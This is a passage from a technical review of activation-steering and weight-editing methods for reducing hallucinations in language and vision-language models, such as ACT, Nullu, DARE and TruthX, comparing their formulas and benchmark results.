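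*Adaptive Activation Steering* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) clusters the differences between activations for true and false answers, rather than the answers themselves. For each TruthfulQA question, its method, ACT, averages the last-token activations over the true answers and subtracts the average over the false ones. K-means sorts these differences into three clusters, or two when there are only 40 training questions. For each cluster, ACT then trains separate probes and selects the 24 heads where those probes are most accurate.

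ACT doesn't pick a cluster at run time. It adds the vectors of all the clusters, so a head's output z becomes

z′ = z + α Σ (1 − p_c(z) + β) v_c

where the sum runs over the clusters c. Here p_c(z) is the probability of truth according to cluster c's probe, and v_c is the cluster's vector, which is zero if the head isn't on that cluster's list. The constants α and β set the strength. If one probe already rates the output as truthful, ACT adds less of that cluster's vector.

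The ablation on LLaMA-7B separates the clusters from the adaptive strength. Informativeness here is the joint score divided by the truth score:

| Version | Joint score | Truth score | Informativeness | MC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 23.1 | 24.0 | 96 | 25.3 |
| One vector, fixed strength | 27.6 | 29.3 | 94 | 27.7 |
| One vector, adaptive strength | 29.7 | 31.3 | 95 | 28.3 |
| Three clusters, fixed strength | 40.4 | 54.0 | 75 | 28.6 |
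| Three clusters, adaptive strength | 42.3 | 58.0 | 73 | 28.8 |

Clustering seems to account for most of the gain, at least in free text. But with the strength fixed, the formula adds the same total vector to a head for every question, so the rise from 27.6 to 40.4 can't come from matching the edit to the kind of error. It could come from editing more heads (up to 72, if the three lists don't overlap) or from adding a larger total vector. A single vector on 72 heads would have been a useful comparison.

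ACT also makes answers much less informative, and not only in the smallest model. On LLaMA-65B with worked examples in the prompt, it raised the truth score from 58.1% to 72.3% but the joint score only from 48.8% to 50.4%, so informativeness fell from 84% to 70%. Ten human experts rated 47.9% of the edited LLaMA-7B's answers as truthful, compared with the automatic judge's 58.0%, although the experts and the judge nearly agreed on the unedited model. Wang and colleagues leave the effect on helpfulness open.

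### Choosing one vector for each input

*Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that chooses a steering vector for each question at run time. The method divides questions about images from two datasets, SEED and AMBER, into four clusters by meaning. It creates false answers by reversing a yes or no or by picking a wrong option. Each cluster's steering vector is the average of the attention-head outputs for true answers minus those for false answers. Each cluster also has a key, the average of its questions' embeddings (vectors from a separate model that represent the meaning of a sentence). For a new question, the method uses the steering vector of the cluster whose key is closest to the question's embedding by cosine similarity. It adds this vector to the heads with the largest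 differences, along with a second vector that is the same for all questions and strengthens attention to the image.

On four parts of MME, a yes-or-no test about images, the full method raised LLaVA-1.5's total score from 565 to 660 and Qwen-VL's from 587 to 633. When Yin and colleagues merged the four truth vectors into one fixed vector, scores were lower than with the full method on every part, and Qwen-VL did worse on questions about position than it did with no edit. They also tried two to five clusters and found four best for both models, but they measured this on MME, so four may not be best on other benchmarks.

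The share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with a hallucinated object fell from 51.0% to 30.8%, or to 34.2% with only the truth vector. Clustering may have contributed little to this result, because the choice of vector depends only on the text of the request. Captioning tests normally use the same request for every image, and in that case every image gets the same vector.

The selection rule also always chooses a vector. A request for a poem about a photo would still get the closest truth vector, which could interfere with the request. With an algorithm like HDBSCAN, which can label an input as noise, the method could leave the model unchanged for such inputs.

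*IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) chooses the edit vector based on the activation instead of the wording. In each head, it runs k-means separately on the outputs for true and false answers, with the same number of clusters for each. It then pairs each false cluster with a true one and takes the vector between their centres. At run time, one version uses the vector for the nearest centre. Another, called min-perp, uses the vector with the smallest component perpendicular to the current activation, so that the edit changes the activation's direction as little as possible.

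Across six instruction-tuned models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, min-perp raised the joint score on TruthfulQA by a relative 34.2% on average, compared with 16.2% for ITI. It scored higher than ITI on four of the models and lower on Mistral 7B and Gemma2 9B. Both methods averaged a truth score of about 90%, up from 87% with no edit, but informativeness averaged 85% with min-perp, 76% with ITI and 73% with no edit. On Llama2 7B, refusals fell from 36.5% of answers to 8.1%. Choosing the vector by input therefore made the models more likely to answer, but no more truthful than ITI did. This is close to the reverse of ACT's result, and is better for a user who wants the question answered.

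The ablations fit poorly with the idea that each cluster is a different kind of error. *IDEEA* pairs clusters so that their vectors are as parallel as possible, which limits how different the corrections can be. Choosing the nearest true and false clusters separately for each input, without this constraint, lowered the joint score on all six models compared with the nearest-centre version, by 3.3 points on average. Using the silhouette score to set the number of clusters in each head lowered the score by another 4.1 points. If each cluster were a different kind of error, using the number of clusters that best fits the data should steer the model well, though noisy silhouette scores could also explain the drop.

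### When many vectors act like one

Averaging the vectors (2, 1) and (−2, 1) from the earlier example gives back (0, 1). Makarov (2026), in *One Vector or Many?*, proves a general form of this for methods that pair true and false clusters in proportion to their sizes. If p_i is the share of source examples in cluster i, D_i is that cluster's vector and Δ is the plain mean difference, then Σ p_i D_i = Δ. A method that mixes the vectors with weights w_i(x), which depend on the input x and add up to 1, therefore makes the edit

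d(x) = Δ + Σ (w_i(x) − p_i) D_i

Clustering changes the edit only to the extent that the weights differ from the cluster sizes. In the example, weights of 0.55 and 0.45 give (0.2, 1), which is nearly the plain mean, while weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give (1.6, 1).

Makarov tested clustering on toxic text, not hallucination, in Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B. With the default settings of CHaRS, an existing method with four clusters, the weights for a typical token stayed within about 2% of the cluster sizes. In eight tests, CHaRS was statistically equivalent to adding the plain mean difference. At high strength, a variant with 32 clusters, which sends each token mainly to the nearest ones, left 37–39% less toxicity than the mean vector on Gemma and 51–61% less on Granite. But combining the same clusters into a nearly constant vector also left about 30% less toxicity than the mean vector. Much of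 the benefit could therefore come from finding a better single direction, which comparing a clustered method only with the plain mean would not reveal.

### Kinds of error, or topics and phrasings?

The evidence for distinct kinds of error is mostly t-SNE plots, which show high-dimensional points in two dimensions and tend to keep neighbours together. In *Adaptive Activation Steering*, the corrections for six TruthfulQA categories form visible clumps, and the two categories about confusion lie close together. However, the questions in those two categories also share an unusual form, a long description that ends in something like "His name is Donald what?" The logical-falsehood questions have their own pattern, such as "Is every cat a cat?", so the clumps could reflect phrasing as easily as the kind of error.

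Yin and colleagues group questions by meaning before looking at any activations, so their clusters are topics. The clusters may also follow format, since the two source datasets mix multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. Qian and colleagues found that this difference in format almost completely changes which heads matter. Topic clusters can still be useful for steering, but they don't show that a model has separate mechanisms of hallucination.

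Three tests would help to tell these explanations apart. One is to repeat the clustering with different random seeds or different halves of the data and check whether the same questions stay together. Another is to apply the clusters to a new dataset, with other topics and phrasings, and see whether choosing by cluster still beats a single vector. The third is to replace the clusters with random groups of equal size. Each random group's average should be close to the overall mean, so a method that picks one vector would behave almost like single-vector steering. For ACT, random groups would keep the extra vectors and heads while removing any meaning from the clusters. The main experiments cover these tests only in part:

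| Method | Different seeds | New dataset | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | No | Yes, but not against a single vector | No |
| Yin and colleagues | No | Yes, but not against a single vector | No |
| *IDEEA* | No; keeps the best of 10 runs | Only for toxicity, against a single vector | No |
| Makarov (toxicity) | Three seeds | Yes, against a single vector | No, but a nearly constant vector |

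On new data, ACT raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy from 50.6% to 52.5% on Natural Questions and from 35.0% to 36.9% on MMLU. Li and colleagues reported larger gains for ITI, of 4 to 5 points, but the unedited scores differ, so the set-ups weren't identical. Yin and colleagues raised LLaVA-1.5 from 52.8% to 62.3% on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, and Qwen-VL from 46.4% to 48.0%. Both results show that the whole method transfers, but neither isolates the effect of clustering. *IDEEA* comes closer to isolating it, in a test on toxicity. With vectors from one dataset and prompts from another, Llama3 8B gave safe responses 84.7% of the time using the nearest-centre version, 79.1% using ITI and 74.0% with no edit. Min-perp, the better version on TruthfulQA, reached only 78.9%.

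Clusters that pass all three tests might still reflect topic, because a topic can be stable and can recur in new data. Huang recommends checking truth directions with paraphrases that preserve the fact and with matched statements whose labels are reversed. The same checks would work for clusters. A reworded question should stay in its cluster, and two questions on the same topic should fall in different clusters if the model gets them wrong for different reasons.

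Researchers can also define the kinds of hallucination first and then look for them in the activations. *From Prerequisites to Predictions* (2026) proposes three: drifting towards the centre of the embedding space when context is weak, committing to a wrong but coherent cluster, and having no suitable cluster because training never covered the combination. According to *Whitening Reveals Cluster Commitment as the Geometric Separator of Hallucination Types* (2026), an earlier test induced all three in GPT-2-small, a much smaller model than those above. The size of the hidden-state vectors distinguished the third kind, but the first two did not separate from each other in the full space. To separate them, the paper proposes measuring commitment to a cluster after whitening, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction.

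## How is a located direction or subspace changed?

Probes, saliency scores and clustering all lead to one or more vectors. An edit also needs a rule for using them, and different rules can treat the same vector very differently. Let h be the activation to edit, and let v be a direction of length 1 that points from truthful outputs towards hallucinated ones, so that v·h is the amount of v in h. (ITI's vectors point towards truth, so ITI adds where the formulas below subtract.)

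### Five kinds of edit

The simplest edit subtracts the same vector from every activation, with a strength α that the researcher sets:

h′ = h − αv

Projection removes exactly as much of v as the activation contains:

h′ = h − (v·h)v

Damping removes only a fraction c of it, between 0 and 1:

h′ = h − c(v·h)v

Rotation needs a second direction u, at right angles to v, to define a plane. It turns the part of h in that plane through an angle φ and leaves the rest alone. If a = v·h and b = u·h, the new components are

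a′ = a cos φ − b sin φ

b′ = a sin φ + b cos φ

In the most general kind, a rule g decides how much of v to subtract from the current activation:

h′ = h − g(h)v

Projection and damping are special cases in which g(h) is proportional to v·h. Other rules act only when a probe detects a likely error, or cap the component along v.

Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1). The component along v is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. Projection subtracts 2.0 × v, which is (1.2, 1.6), and leaves (0.8, −0.6). Subtracting v once leaves (1.4, 0.2). The table also shows what each edit does to a second activation, (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along v:

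| Edit | (2, 1) becomes | Component along v | (0.8, −0.6) becomes | Component along v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 2.0 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |
| Subtract v once | (1.4, 0.2) | 1.0 | (0.2, −1.4) | −1.0 |
| Project v out | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |
| Damp by half | (1.4, 0.2) | 1.0 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |
| Rotate by 36.9° | (2.2, −0.4) | 1.0 | (0.28, −0.96) | −0.6 |
| Cap at 0.5 | (1.1, −0.2) | 0.5 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |

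Subtracting v and damping by half give the same result for the first activation but not for the second. The second has no component along v, so subtracting v pushes it below zero, possibly into a range the model rarely uses. Projection can't overshoot because it sets the component to zero, but zero may not be a good value. If truthful outputs average 5 along v and hallucinated ones average 7, projection moves both far from their usual values.

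Rotation keeps the activation's length at √5, but only by raising the component along u from 1.0 to 2.0, so it can still change the model's decision on an unrelated token. ORBIT, one of the methods Huang reviews, adds gates that depend on the input.

These edits can also be applied to a subspace. If the columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, projecting it out of an activation h gives h′ = (I − VVᵀ)h, where I is the identity matrix. A larger subspace makes an edit more flexible only if the edit's mix of directions varies with the activation. Huang points out that projecting a fixed steering vector onto a large subspace and adding the result still moves every activation along the same line.

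### Writing the projection into the weights

*Nullu* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) turned projection into a permanent change to a model's weights. *Nullu* and most of the refinements below target vision-language models, so their results mainly concern invented objects in image captions and provide little evidence about false facts in text.

Nullu starts from pairs of captions for the same image. One is accurate, and the other is a version to which GPT-3.5 has added objects that a model would be likely to hallucinate, such as things that often appear together. Nullu runs both captions through the model with the image and averages each caption's activations over its tokens at a given layer. Subtracting the accurate caption's average from the false one's gives a difference vector eᵢ for pair i, and these vectors form the rows of a matrix E.

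Singular value decomposition factors this matrix as E = UΣVᵀ. The first column of V is the unit vector v that makes Σ(eᵢ·v)² as large as possible, so it is the direction along which the differences are largest overall. The second column does the same among directions at right angles to the first, and so on. Nullu keeps the first k columns as its hallucination subspace, and replaces the feed-forward weights W with

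W′ = (I − VVᵀ)W

Let n be the list of neuron values in a feed-forward block, which normally adds Wn to the residual stream. Replacing W with (I − VVᵀ)W makes the block add (I − VVᵀ)Wn, the same result as projecting its output. This multiplication happens once, before anyone uses the model, and the new matrix is the same size as the old one, so the edited model runs at its original speed. Fixed damping and fixed rotation can go into the weights in the same way, because each multiplies the activation by a constant matrix. A cap or a gate can't, because its effect depends on an activation computed only when the model runs.

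Editing the weights is equivalent to projecting v out of the block's output, but not out of the residual stream. If the stream has a component of 1.5 along v and the block would add another 0.5, editing the weights leaves 1.5, while projecting v out of the stream leaves 0. If the block adds a bias after multiplying by W, the edit must also project v out of the bias.

The edit also depends on which side of the weight matrix the projection is on. When activations are written as columns, (I − VVᵀ)W filters the matrix's output and W(I − VVᵀ) filters its input. Writing activations as rows swaps the two. Yang and colleagues use both conventions, so their formula alone doesn't show whether they filtered the input or the output.

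The Nullu paper also compares its method with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. In a simplified one-layer model, the first DPO update contains the same difference between hallucinated and truthful activations that Nullu removes. The update also contains a second term that depends on the output words, so the two methods are related but not equivalent.

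### What deleting the subspace did

The main test is CHAIR, which compares the objects named in a caption with those people labelled in the image. In captions of up to 64 tokens from three open vision-language models, Nullu cut the share with at least one hallucinated object from 20.4% to 15.2% for LLaVA-1.5, from 32.4% to 21.4% for MiniGPT-4, and from 22.9% to 15.6% for mPLUG-Owl2.

Part of this gain comes from the decoding method. The unedited models used greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step. On LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, Nullu used beam search, which keeps several partial captions and compares their overall probability. Beam search alone lowered the rates to 19.5% and 30.1%.

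Later re-runs on LLaVA-1.5 gave less favourable results. Ali, Zoabi and Wolf (2025), in *Suppressing VLM Hallucinations with Spectral Representation Filtering*, tried several configurations of Nullu and reported the best. Lee, Lee and Park (2026), in *DARE to Mitigate Hallucination*, ran it again:

| Run by | Greedy, no edit | Beam search, no edit | Nullu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 20.4% | 19.5% | 15.2% (beam) |
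| Ali and colleagues | 19.5% | 18.3% | 20.0% (greedy), 18.8% (beam) |
| Lee and colleagues | 24.3% | 22.6% | 20.5% |

Ali and colleagues found that, with matched decoding, Nullu had no benefit on LLaVA-1.5 but helped on the other two models. For example, it lowered MiniGPT-4's hallucination rate from 28.1% to 25.7% with greedy decoding.

The number of directions removed, k, may explain some of the disagreement. In the original experiments on LLaVA-1.5, removing 2 directions left the hallucination rate at 20.2%, removing 4 lowered it to 15.2%, and removing 8 or 16 gave 17.8% and 17.2%. The rise after k = 4 suggests that each extra direction does not just remove more of the cause of hallucination. In those experiments, k was also chosen by testing values on CHAIR itself, which favours values that scored well by chance.

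On POPE, the yes-or-no test about objects, Nullu raised MiniGPT-4's accuracy from 64.3% to 77.2% when the absent objects were chosen at random. The unedited model answered "yes" to almost everything, so it recognized 97.1% of the objects that were present. The edited model made far fewer false claims overall, but it recognized only 78.5% of the present objects, wrongly answering "no" about the rest.

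The words most closely associated with the deleted directions in LLaVA-1.5 include "background", "nearby", "left", "right" and "position". Yang and colleagues found that these overlap with words the model uses often when the image is distorted, and concluded that the subspace reflects the language model's tendencies. Phrases such as "in the background" often introduce an extra object, so suppressing them could well reduce hallucinated objects, but answering a question about what is in the background also requires these words.

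### Damping instead of deleting

Deleting a direction also removes whatever else the model uses it for. In an example from *HIME* (Akl, Khamis and colleagues, 2026), LLaVA-1.5 describes a bedroom and invents a chair and a couch. Nullu removes the chair from the description, but also the bed, which is in the image.

Spectral representation filtering, the method of Ali and colleagues, weakens directions by different amounts instead. It averages the matrices eᵢeᵢᵀ over all caption pairs and finds the eigenvectors of the result. Each eigenvalue λⱼ measures how large the differences are along eigenvector j. The method then multiplies the component along that eigenvector by

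1 ÷ (1 + αλⱼ)

and writes this into the matrix with which the feed-forward block adds to the residual stream. The proposed rule for α keeps 10% of the component with the largest eigenvalue, which means αλ₁ = 9. A direction with an eigenvalue a hundredth as large then keeps 1 ÷ 1.09, or about 92%.

With greedy decoding, the share of captions with a hallucinated object fell from 19.5% to 15.5% on LLaVA-1.5 and from 28.1% to 17.8% on MiniGPT-4. Nullu reached 20.0% and 25.7% in the same experiments. However, the edit strength α may have been tuned somewhat. Ali and colleagues say they did not choose it from benchmark scores, but they used 70 for captions and 6 for the question-answering tests, and a rule based only on the model's activations could not give two values for the same model.

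They also ran a rare comparison of different edits based on the same kind of contrast, using LLaVA-1.5-7B on A-OKVQA, a set of questions that require reasoning about images:

| Edit | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 72.5% |
| Subtract the mean difference | 72.8% |
| Nullu (full projection) | 75.0% |
| Filter based on singular vectors | 75.3% |
| Spectral filter | 75.5% |

Subtracting a fixed vector did almost nothing, while the three edits based on a subspace each added 2.5 to 3 points. Ali and colleagues attribute the advantage of the last row to information in the covariance matrix that singular vectors lack. But EᵀE = VΣ²Vᵀ, so the eigenvectors of their matrix are the same directions as Nullu's singular vectors, and a difference in directions did not cause the gap of 0.2 points. More surprisingly, nearly all the gain appeared only when they filtered layers 16–24 and 24–32 together, since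 filtering either range alone gave at most 72.6%.

HIME keeps Nullu's approach but varies the strength by layer. It feeds the model an accurate and a false caption, collects all the attention weights in a layer for each, and makes a histogram of their sizes. The layer's score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two histograms, a measure of how much two distributions differ. HIME then multiplies the weights by

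I − sVVᵀ

where s is between 0 and 1, and is larger for layers with lower scores. The idea is that a layer whose attention looks the same for true and false captions is confusing the two, and needs the strongest edit. A histogram ignores where the attention goes, though. A layer that gives 70% to a dog and 10% to a wall has the same histogram as one that does the reverse, so a low score doesn't show that a layer has failed to tell the captions apart.

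HIME cut the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 32.4% to 16.8% on MiniGPT-4 (a 48% reduction) and from 22.9% to 15.4% on mPLUG-Owl2 (33%). Akl and colleagues report an average reduction of 61.8% on CHAIR across these two models and LLaVA-1.5, which is inconsistent with the individual results because the average would be only about 60% even if LLaVA-1.5's rate fell to zero. On MME, HIME raised LLaVA-1.5's counting score from 118 to 156, compared with 121 for Nullu, but slightly lowered its colour score. GPT-4V rated the edited model's descriptions as more accurate than the unedited model's but slightly less detailed.

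### Which contrast should define the subspace?

The formulas can remove only what shows up in the examples. Nullu's examples keep the same image and vary the text, while two other methods vary the image instead.

*VCE* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces visual contrastive editing, which needs no labels. The method adds noise to an image, which makes the model rely more on learned language patterns, and records how the activations change. It averages these changes, giving more weight to tokens whose scores shift most, then finds the main directions of change and projects them out of the weights. On LLaVA-1.5, the share of captions with a hallucinated object fell from 19.3% to 15.4%. An answer took 7.2 seconds with or without the edit, compared with 14.1 seconds for visual contrastive decoding, which runs the model on both a clean and a distorted image. The results for different layers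 and values of k are all within 0.3 points of Nullu's, which is surprisingly close given that the subspaces come from different contrasts and random seeds alone can cause larger differences.

*Fighting Hallucinations with Counterfactuals* (Dastmalchi, An and colleagues, 2026) describes CIPHER, which uses a diffusion model to redraw 5,000 photographs with objects that the original captions don't mention. It pairs each altered image with its original caption and looks for the directions in which the activations shift. It then projects the activations away from these directions as the model generates each token, leaving the weights unchanged. With 8 directions of 4,096 numbers each, this adds about 65,000 multiplications per layer for each token, few compared with the roughly 200 million weights in one layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B. The hallucination rate on LLaVA-1.5 was 20.4% without the edit and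 13.1% with it, but the first figure used greedy decoding and the second used beam search.

Lee and colleagues object to all subspaces estimated only from supplied text, because a model given a ready-made caption never has to choose a word, and hallucinations arise when it does. In their tests on LLaVA-1.5, the correct word usually stayed among the model's top five candidates even when the supplied caption was false. Editing with a subspace from such captions barely changed the gap between the scores of the correct and hallucinated words, so the model often chose the same word as before. The edit also reduced attention to the image by an average of 7.5% in layers 16–31.

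Their method, DARE, combines three subspaces. The first is Nullu's. For the second, the model writes its own captions, and DARE finds the point where each hallucinated object first appears. It records how the activation changed from one token to the next over the last three steps, and takes the main directions of those changes. For the third, it compares pairs of photographs that are identical except that one object is missing from one of them. It projects the first two subspaces out of the feed-forward weights and the third out of the matrix that writes the attention heads' output to the residual stream. On LLaVA-1.5, the parts had these effects:

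| Subspaces removed | Captions with a hallucinated object |
|---|---|
| None | 24.3% |
| Supplied text only | 20.5% |
| Model's own writing only | 17.6% |
| Image pairs only | 17.8% |
| Own writing and image pairs | 15.6% |
| All three | 14.9% |

The subspace from the model's own writing had a larger effect than the one from supplied text, which supports the objection. The supplied-text subspace added only 0.7 points to the result from the other two, well within the spread between runs. With all three subspaces, the drop in attention to the image was 2.3%.

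DARE builds the second subspace from the changes before hallucinated objects, without comparing them with the changes before real ones. Some of the subspace's directions could therefore represent that the model is about to name any object, and removing them would reduce correct mentions too. LLaVA-1.5's captions did not become less similar to reference captions, which is reassuring, but counting the real objects they left out would test this more directly.

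DARE also helped much less on newer models. It lowered the rate from 36.4% to 33.2% on Qwen3-VL-8B and from 33.4% to 30.9% on Gemma-3-12B, reductions of 9% and 7%, compared with 39% on LLaVA-1.5. HIME reduced the rate on Qwen3-VL-8B by 29%, from 8.4% to 6.0%. The unedited model's rate was much higher in the DARE experiments, which suggests that the captions in the two sets of experiments differed greatly in length or style.

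The same problem affects comparisons on the older models, where the unedited rates also vary:

| Method | MiniGPT-4 | Reduction | mPLUG-Owl2 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nullu | 32.4% → 21.4% | 34% | 22.9% → 15.6% | 32% |
| Spectral filtering | 28.1% → 17.8% | 37% | 20.6% → 15.4% | 25% |
| HIME | 32.4% → 16.8% | 48% | 22.9% → 15.4% | 33% |
| Visual contrastive editing | 30.4% → 21.7% | 29% | 20.1% → 15.3% | 24% |
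| CIPHER | 32.4% → 18.5% | 43% | 22.9% → 13.6% | 41% |
| DARE | 35.9% → 22.6% | 37% | 25.0% → 16.8% | 33% |

### Damping whatever departs from the context

Dynamic contextual orthogonalization needs no examples of hallucination. Zhao, Hu and colleagues tested it on the text-only models Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3-70B-Instruct in *Hallucinations as Orthogonal Noise* (2026). They assume that the residual stream entering a layer represents the context so far, and that an attention head whose output points in an unrelated direction is more likely to be adding an error.

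The method rescales the stream to a vector c of length 1, and splits each head's output o into a part along c and a part at right angles to it. With c = (0.6, 0.8) and o = (2, 1), these parts are (1.2, 1.6) and (0.8, −0.6). The arithmetic is the same as in the earlier example, but here the part along the direction is the one to keep. The method then computes

r = (length of the right-angled part) ÷ (length of o)

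for every head in the layer, which is 1 ÷ √5, or 0.45, in the example. It converts each r to a z-score, the number of standard deviations above the layer's average. Finally, it multiplies the right-angled part by

w = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(β(z − τ)))

where τ sets how unusual a head must be before the method suppresses it, and β sets how sharply the suppression begins. If w = 0.5, the head contributes (1.2, 1.6) + 0.5 × (0.8, −0.6) = (1.6, 1.3). Both c and w depend on the current activation, so this edit can't go into the weights.

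The assumption behind the method is questionable, because a head that copies "France" to a later token is useful for adding information that wasn't already there. Huang also warns that new evidence may well be orthogonal to an old belief. The distinction is even harder to make in high dimensions. In the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3-8B, a random vector would have an r of about 0.9999, so the z-scores may depend on very small differences between heads.

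The results are mostly positive but uneven. On the 8B model, accuracy on questions with a retrieved passage rose from 69.7% to 75.0%, and IFEval's strict accuracy per prompt rose from 70.2% to 74.7%. On the 70B model, accuracy with a retrieved passage rose from 71.1% to 79.5%, and the IFEval score rose from 77.5% to 85.8%. However, the 70B model's MC1 score on TruthfulQA fell from 49.6% to 48.2%. Its accuracy on NQ-Swap, where the passage contradicts what the model learned in training, fell from 76.1% to 75.3%, although the method is meant to improve how well the model follows the context. Zhao and colleagues set τ and β separately for different kinds of task, so the gains on IFEval and on retrieved passages may come from different settings. A deployed model would need one setting for everything or a way to recognize the task.

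### Which tokens receive the edit

Editing activations also requires choosing which token positions to edit. The model predicts the first token of the answer at the last prompt position, the second at the position of the first answer token, and so on. At each position, every attention head computes a key, which helps determine how much later tokens attend to that position, and a value, which those tokens copy. Models normally cache keys and values and reuse them, so a change to them lasts for the rest of the answer.

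Suppose a prompt has 50 tokens, the answer has 100, and the edit acts on the residual stream halfway up the model:

| Tokens edited | Number of positions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 1 | Changes the first word directly. Later words feel it through that word, and through one position's keys and values in the layers above. |
| All prompt tokens | 50 | Also changes the stored form of the question, the passage and the instructions, which every later word consults. |
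| Each new token | 99 | Leaves the stored prompt intact but acts on every prediction after the first. |

Editing a single token position might be enough for a one-word answer such as "Paris", but the edit's influence is likely to fade over a long answer. Editing the prompt tokens can change how the model processes a request for exactly three bullet points, even if the bullet points themselves are generated without edits. Editing every generated token affects punctuation and formatting as well as facts, and the effects can build up because later tokens attend to the altered keys and values of earlier ones.

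A weight edit such as Nullu's acts on all 149 positions and, in a vision-language model, on the image tokens too. CIPHER applies the same projection formula at each generation step, so the two methods differ in when they act as well as in where their subspaces come from. The examples used to estimate a subspace also may not come from every stage the edit affects. Nullu estimates its directions from finished captions, but its edited weights also process the user's question.

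Huang recommends comparing these choices with the same examples, layers and size of edit, and scoring both the first disputed name and the accuracy of the rest of the answer. Researchers should also report whether they used a cache, because the same formula and vector can produce different answers with and without one. When a program edits only the newest token, keeping the cache preserves the altered keys and values of earlier edited tokens, while recomputing the whole text at each step returns those tokens to their unedited state.

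## Can one edit reduce both factual errors and unfaithfulness?

Most edits target one kind of error, and reducing it can make the other kind worse. In the preprint of *One SPACE to Rule Them All*, Wang and colleagues compare two such methods on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. TruthX, an edit for factual accuracy, raised the joint TruthfulQA score from 57.6% to 63.6% but cut the PDTB score from 17.4% to 5.8%. PDTB tests how well a model follows the relations between events in a text. Context-aware decoding, which favours the supplied text, raised the PDTB score to 20.0% but lowered the joint TruthfulQA score to 54.2%. Wang and colleagues designed their own method, SPACE, to improve both scores with a single edit.

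### TruthX and context-aware decoding

*TruthX* (Zhang, Yu and Feng, 2024) trains an auto-encoder, a network that compresses each activation into two short vectors, t for truthfulness and m for meaning, and then rebuilds the activation from them. The training data are the outputs of attention and feed-forward blocks on true and false answers to TruthfulQA questions, limited to tokens that appear in both answers so that a word in a true answer is compared with the same word in a false one. Training pulls together the t vectors of answers with the same label and separates those of answers with different labels. It also pulls together the m vectors of the same word in the two answers and separates those of different words.

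If δ is the average t for true answers minus the average t for false ones, and D is the part of the network that rebuilds activations, the edit is

x′ = x + α[D(m, t + δ) − D(m, t − δ)]

The vector that TruthX adds depends on m and t, so it varies with the activation, while ITI always adds the same vector. TruthX edits the 10 of the 64 blocks where its probes are most accurate. When asked what happens if you pick up a penny, the unedited model answers that you will have good luck. With the edit reversed, the model's answer includes "a magical land of pennies and rainbows".

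The size of TruthX's benefit depends on the experiment. Zhang and colleagues, who used fine-tuned GPT-3 models as judges, found that it raised LLaMA-2-7B-Chat's joint score from 31.9% to 65.5%. The SPACE comparison, which used fine-tuned LLaMA-2 models as judges, gives a similar edited score of 63.6%, but the unedited scores in the two experiments are 26 points apart. On TruthfulQA, Zhang and colleagues also edited much more strongly for multiple choice (α = 4.5) than for free text (α = 1). Wang and colleagues don't say which strength they used on PDTB.

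Context-aware decoding leaves the activations alone and changes the scores of candidate tokens. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, run the model with and without the passage at every step and compute

new score = (1 + α) × (score with the passage) − α × (score without it)

In their example, a passage lists Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but LLaMA still answers "Two" when asked how many World Cups Argentina has won. Suppose the scores with the passage are 3.0 for "Two" and 2.5 for "Three", and the scores without it are 3.5 and 0.5. With α = 1, "Two" gets 2 × 3.0 − 3.5 = 2.5 and "Three" gets 2 × 2.5 − 0.5 = 4.5, so the model now gives the answer in the passage.

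On NQ-Swap, where the passage contains a false answer that the model is supposed to repeat, this method raised LLaMA-30B's accuracy from 9.6% to 37.7%. It also helped the model follow instructions that conflict with what it has memorized. In MemoTrap, the model is instructed to end a familiar proverb with an unusual word, such as "early" after "Better late than", and LLaMA-30B's accuracy rose from 25.8% to 50.6%. The method can lower accuracy when the passage is correct. FLAN-T5-XXL, which had already been trained on the Natural Questions data, fell from 85.5% to 82.5% on the original passages. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) proposes a variant intended to prevent such regressions.

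Huang explains how the same mechanism can increase factual errors. If a passage contains a wrong date, that date may be the token whose probability drops most when the passage is removed, in which case the formula gives it the largest boost.

### What the two trade-offs consist of

The PDTB score is the product of three percentages. Targeted questions ask about a relation between events that the text supports, such as whether one event caused another. Counterfactual questions suggest a relation that the text does not support, so the model should reject it. Consistency measures whether the model's answers agree with each other. The table gives these parts for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, together with the parts of the joint TruthfulQA score:

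| Method | Targeted | Counterfactual | Consistency | PDTB score | Truth | Informativeness | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 79.3 | 27.1 | 81.2 | 17.4 | 66.9 | 86.1 | 57.6 |
| TruthX | 75.6 | 9.6 | 80.2 | 5.8 | 70.8 | 89.7 | 63.6 |
| ITI | 64.5 | 28.7 | 79.8 | 14.8 | 68.9 | 87.0 | 59.9 |
| Context-aware decoding | 70.5 | 35.4 | 80.1 | 20.0 | 69.0 | 78.5 | 54.2 |
| Fine-tuned on PDTB | 81.5 | 34.9 | 83.2 | 23.7 | 62.8 | 73.3 | 46.1 |
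| Fine-tuned on TruthfulQA | 69.2 | 22.7 | 80.6 | 12.7 | 69.0 | 90.6 | 62.5 |
| SPACE | 82.3 | 35.5 | 89.2 | 26.1 | 71.2 | 94.2 | 67.1 |

Nearly all of TruthX's drop in score comes from the counterfactual questions, where the edited model rejected fewer than one in ten false suggestions about the text. Its other two scores barely changed.

The gain from context-aware decoding is less convincing. The average of the targeted and counterfactual scores was 53.2% without it and 53.0% with it, close to the 50% expected from guessing on yes-or-no questions. The product of the two scores rose because they became more even, although the model didn't get more questions right. On Qwen2-7B-Instruct, however, both scores improved, from 38.0% to 47.6% and from 81.5% to 84.3%.

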